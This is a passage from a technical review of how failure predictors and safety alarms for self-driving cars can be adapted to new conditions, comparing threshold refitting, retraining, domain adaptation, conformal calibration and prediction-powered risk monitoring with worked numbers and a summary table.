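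In the worked example where half the safe images look strange, retraining might bring the average score of those images back from 2 to 0. It might also lower the average for failures from 2 to 1, because the failures happen in rain as well. At the old threshold, the false alarm rate would then fall from 35% to 5% and the detection rate from 64% to 26%. A developer who has only safe drives would see the drop in false alarms but not the drop in detection.

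The check on the policy in step 2 is meant to keep dangerous images out, but the policy's uncertainty can be low even when it is wrong. On the narrow Jungle track, Stocco and Tonella found a few frames in which the dropout uncertainty hadn't yet risen although the car's position showed a problem. Position can also miss danger, because a car can be centred a second before it reaches an icy bend.

Safe and dangerous images can also be almost identical. In Gupta and colleagues' study, the runway classifier made most of its mistakes near the boundary between positions from which the aircraft stays on the runway and those from which it leaves. They show two images that look alike, only one of which leads to a failure. An autoencoder retrained on the safe image would probably reproduce the dangerous one better too. Gupta and colleagues recommend updating the detector as more failure data comes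 in, but that data doesn't exist before the first failures.

A developer can reduce the risk by keeping a fixed set of known failures, for example from a simulator, and checking after each update that the predictor still detects them. Stocco and Tonella list this kind of retesting as a challenge but don't try to solve it.

People can also review the alarms before the system learns from them. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (Weiß, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the servers behind an automated valet parking service. The system monitors processor and memory use, not driving, for anomalies. A software update lowered its F1 score, which weights precision and detection rate equally, from 0.69 to 0.52. Retraining with an operator's feedback raised the score to 0.65 without making the system worse on the old data.

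However, the system treats an alarm as false unless the operator confirms it. Weiß and colleagues chose this rule to avoid tiring operators with too many alarms. The rule would be risky in a car, because if a busy operator overlooked a genuine alarm, retraining would make the system less likely to raise a similar one again.

### Adapting to unlabelled images

A developer can adjust the predictor to give more consistent answers on unfamiliar images, rather than decide which images are safe. This is a form of domain adaptation, which means fitting a trained model to data from a different source. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) apply it to a predictor that uses the last few camera images and steering commands to estimate the probability that the car will be safe a set number of frames later.

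Some versions of the predictor make the estimate in a single step. Others first forecast future camera images, and a second network, the evaluator, then judges whether they show a safe situation. The forecast images become blurred and distorted, so they differ from the real images used to train the evaluator.

The adaptation runs separately for each forecast image:

1. Make several altered copies of the image, for example by rotating or shifting it or changing its contrast.
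2. Run the evaluator on every copy and average the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe".
3. Calculate the entropy of the average, −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p), where p is the averaged probability of "safe". It is highest at p = 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1.
4. Change the evaluator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy.
5. Use the changed evaluator to judge the original image.

Rotating an image slightly shouldn't change whether the car is safe, so an evaluator whose predictions differ between rotated copies is probably relying on something irrelevant. But the entropy also falls if the evaluator becomes confidently wrong about every copy, and the procedure can't detect that.

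Mao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a physical Donkey Car that had to stay in the right-hand lane. They labelled 500 strongly distorted forecasts by hand for the test. The table shows the share of unsafe images that the evaluator judged safe. (The paper calls this the false positive rate, because it counts "safe" as the positive result.)

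| System | Ordinary images | Distorted forecasts | Distorted forecasts after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 0.4% | 53% | 7% |
| Cart and pole | 0.5% | 22% | 17% |
| Donkey Car | 3% | 18% | 9% |

Adaptation recovered 87% of the loss for the racing car, 58% for the Donkey Car and 23% for the cart. Results on ordinary images got slightly worse. After adaptation, the racing car's evaluator probably still raised many false alarms, because its F1 score on the distorted forecasts was only 0.82. If half of those images were unsafe, this score would mean false alarms on about 26% of the safe ones.

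The distortions came from the predictor's own forecasts, not from new weather, a new track or a different car. Mao and colleagues say the adaptation handles only this visual distortion, and they rely on calibration for unfamiliar driving situations. Predictions can also be poor even when the evaluator performs well. On ordinary Donkey Car data, the complete predictors missed 25% to 41% of unsafe situations 30 frames ahead and 37% to 48% at 90 frames.

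### Conformal calibration and exchangeable cases

A developer who can label some cases can use conformal calibration to guarantee a maximum false alarm rate. For a driving alarm it works like this:

1. Choose the highest acceptable false alarm rate α, such as 5%.
2. Record n safe drives and note the highest score in each.
3. Sort the n scores and set the threshold at the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)·(1 − α), rounded up.
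4. Sound the alarm if the score in a new drive goes above the threshold.

With 99 safe drives and α = 5%, k is 95. If a new safe drive is like the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five, so the false alarm rate is at most 5%.

This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution, whereas SelfOracle's thresholds depend on how well a gamma curve fits the scores. But the method needs more safe drives to guarantee a lower rate, with at least 19 for 5%, 99 for 1% and 9,999 for 0.01%.

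The proof assumes that the recorded and new drives are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them wouldn't change the probability of the results. If scores are generally higher in a new city, this assumption fails, no matter how many drives the developer recorded in the first city. Moving from a simulator to a physical car breaks it in the same way. The developer can restore the guarantee by recording new safe drives in the target setting, if later drives there are similar.

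Even then, the guarantee covers only false alarms, so an alarm that detected no more failures than chance would still satisfy it. A developer would need recorded failures from the target setting to guarantee a detection rate in the same way. Farid and colleagues offer limits on both false alarms and missed detections without such recordings, but only for anomalies as their formula defines them.

Mao and colleagues use conformal calibration to put a margin of error around a predicted probability. They first correct the predictor's raw scores with labelled data, so that about 80% of the moments with a predicted safety of 80% turn out to be safe. For one of their simplest Donkey Car predictors, this reduced the average gap between predicted and actual safety at 90 frames from 0.28 to 0.07. They then calculate the margins:

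1. Sort a separate set of labelled cases by predicted probability and divide them into equal groups.
2. Draw many random samples from each group.
3. For each sample, find the difference between the average predicted safety and the share of cases that were actually safe.
4. Sort the differences and choose the margin with the same ranking rule as above.

For the Donkey Car, the average margin was 0.063, so a predicted safety of 0.80 would typically mean a range of 0.74 to 0.86. The margins covered the true differences 98.5% of the time, against a target of 95%. They apply to the average over a group of similar predictions, not to any single moment.

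Mao and colleagues split their recordings at random into calibration and test data, which makes the two sets exchangeable. Their result therefore shows that the method works when its exchangeability assumption holds. The procedure fixes each group's margin in advance, so the margin around a prediction can change only if the prediction moves into another group. A predictor that made a wrong prediction with high confidence on a new road would keep a narrow margin, although Mao and colleagues expect margins to widen when the car meets an unfamiliar situation.

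### Combining a few labels with many guesses

Instead of correcting the alarm, a developer can check whether the driving system's error rate has risen in the new setting. Labelling enough cases by hand is slow, and a failure predictor's guesses may be wrong there. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. They estimate the error rate R as

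R = A + (B − C),

where A is the error rate according to guessed labels on many unlabelled cases, B is the true error rate on a few labelled cases, and C is the error rate according to guessed labels on those same few.

In a hypothetical example, a predictor estimates that an object detector fails on 12% of 1,500 new images. On 100 labelled images, it estimates a failure rate of 10%, but the true rate is 18%. The predictor therefore underestimates the failure rate by about eight percentage points, and the corrected estimate for the new images is 12 + (18 − 10), or 20%.

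The method averages these estimates over time and calculates a lower limit for the average. It raises an alarm when this lower limit exceeds an upper limit for the error rate in the source setting by more than a chosen tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen value, however long the monitoring lasts. Zhang and colleagues set this value at 25% in most of their experiments, which a car company might find too high.

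The guarantee holds however bad the guesses are, because any systematic mistake affects A and C equally on average and cancels out. Bad guesses do make the estimate noisier, which delays the alarm. To limit the delay, the method multiplies both A and C by a factor that it adjusts over time. This factor shrinks when the guesses are only weakly related to the true errors.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the delay by monitoring a language model that answered questions. They used one labelled and 15 unlabelled answers per time step and began adding harder questions at step 200. The true average error passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with labels alone, at step 509 with added guesses from the weakest of five other language models, and at step 450 with guesses from the strongest. Even the earliest alarm required about 170 more labelled answers after the error passed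 the limit.

Part of this delay comes from averaging over the whole period. Suppose a detector fails on 5% of images for 1,000 steps in its home city, then on 15% in a new one, and the tolerance is a rise of two percentage points. The true average doesn't pass 7% until 250 steps after the move. A developer who knows when the car enters a new city should restart the average then.

The labelled cases must also be a random sample of what the car encounters. If engineers label only the images that look odd, B and C no longer represent the rest, and the guarantee is lost. Consecutive video frames are a problem too, because the proof assumes independent cases. The method estimates an average error rate, so a company can use it to find out that its detector does badly in a new city, but not to warn a driver about the next bend.

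### What each method needs

| Method | Data from the target setting | Guarantee | What defeats it | Tests on driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold refitting | Safe drives | None without the conformal rule | Failures that score like safe cases | Thresholds fitted in simulated sunshine only |
| Confidence-weighted retraining | Safe drives, with the policy's uncertainty or the car's position | None | A policy that is confident and wrong | Simulated car, retrained in sunshine |
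| Domain adaptation | Unlabelled images | None | An evaluator that is wrong about every copy | Simulated racing car and physical Donkey Car, on distorted forecasts |
| Conformal calibration | Safe drives for an alarm, labelled outcomes for probabilities | A maximum false alarm rate, or a margin of error | Any later change in conditions | Same two cars, on randomly split data (margins only) |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | A steady supply of labels and many unlabelled cases | A maximum chance of ever raising a false alarm | Labels that aren't a random sample | None, only photographs, language models and telecommunications |

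None of these experiments adapted a driving failure predictor to a new city, or from a simulator to a physical car, and then counted both false alarms and missed failures. For a small car, a developer could measure the detection rate by staging failures, as Buckman and colleagues did in their model town. Even fifty staged failures would give a useful estimate. If the adapted predictor detected 45 of them, its true detection rate for failures of that kind would probably be between 78% and 97%.
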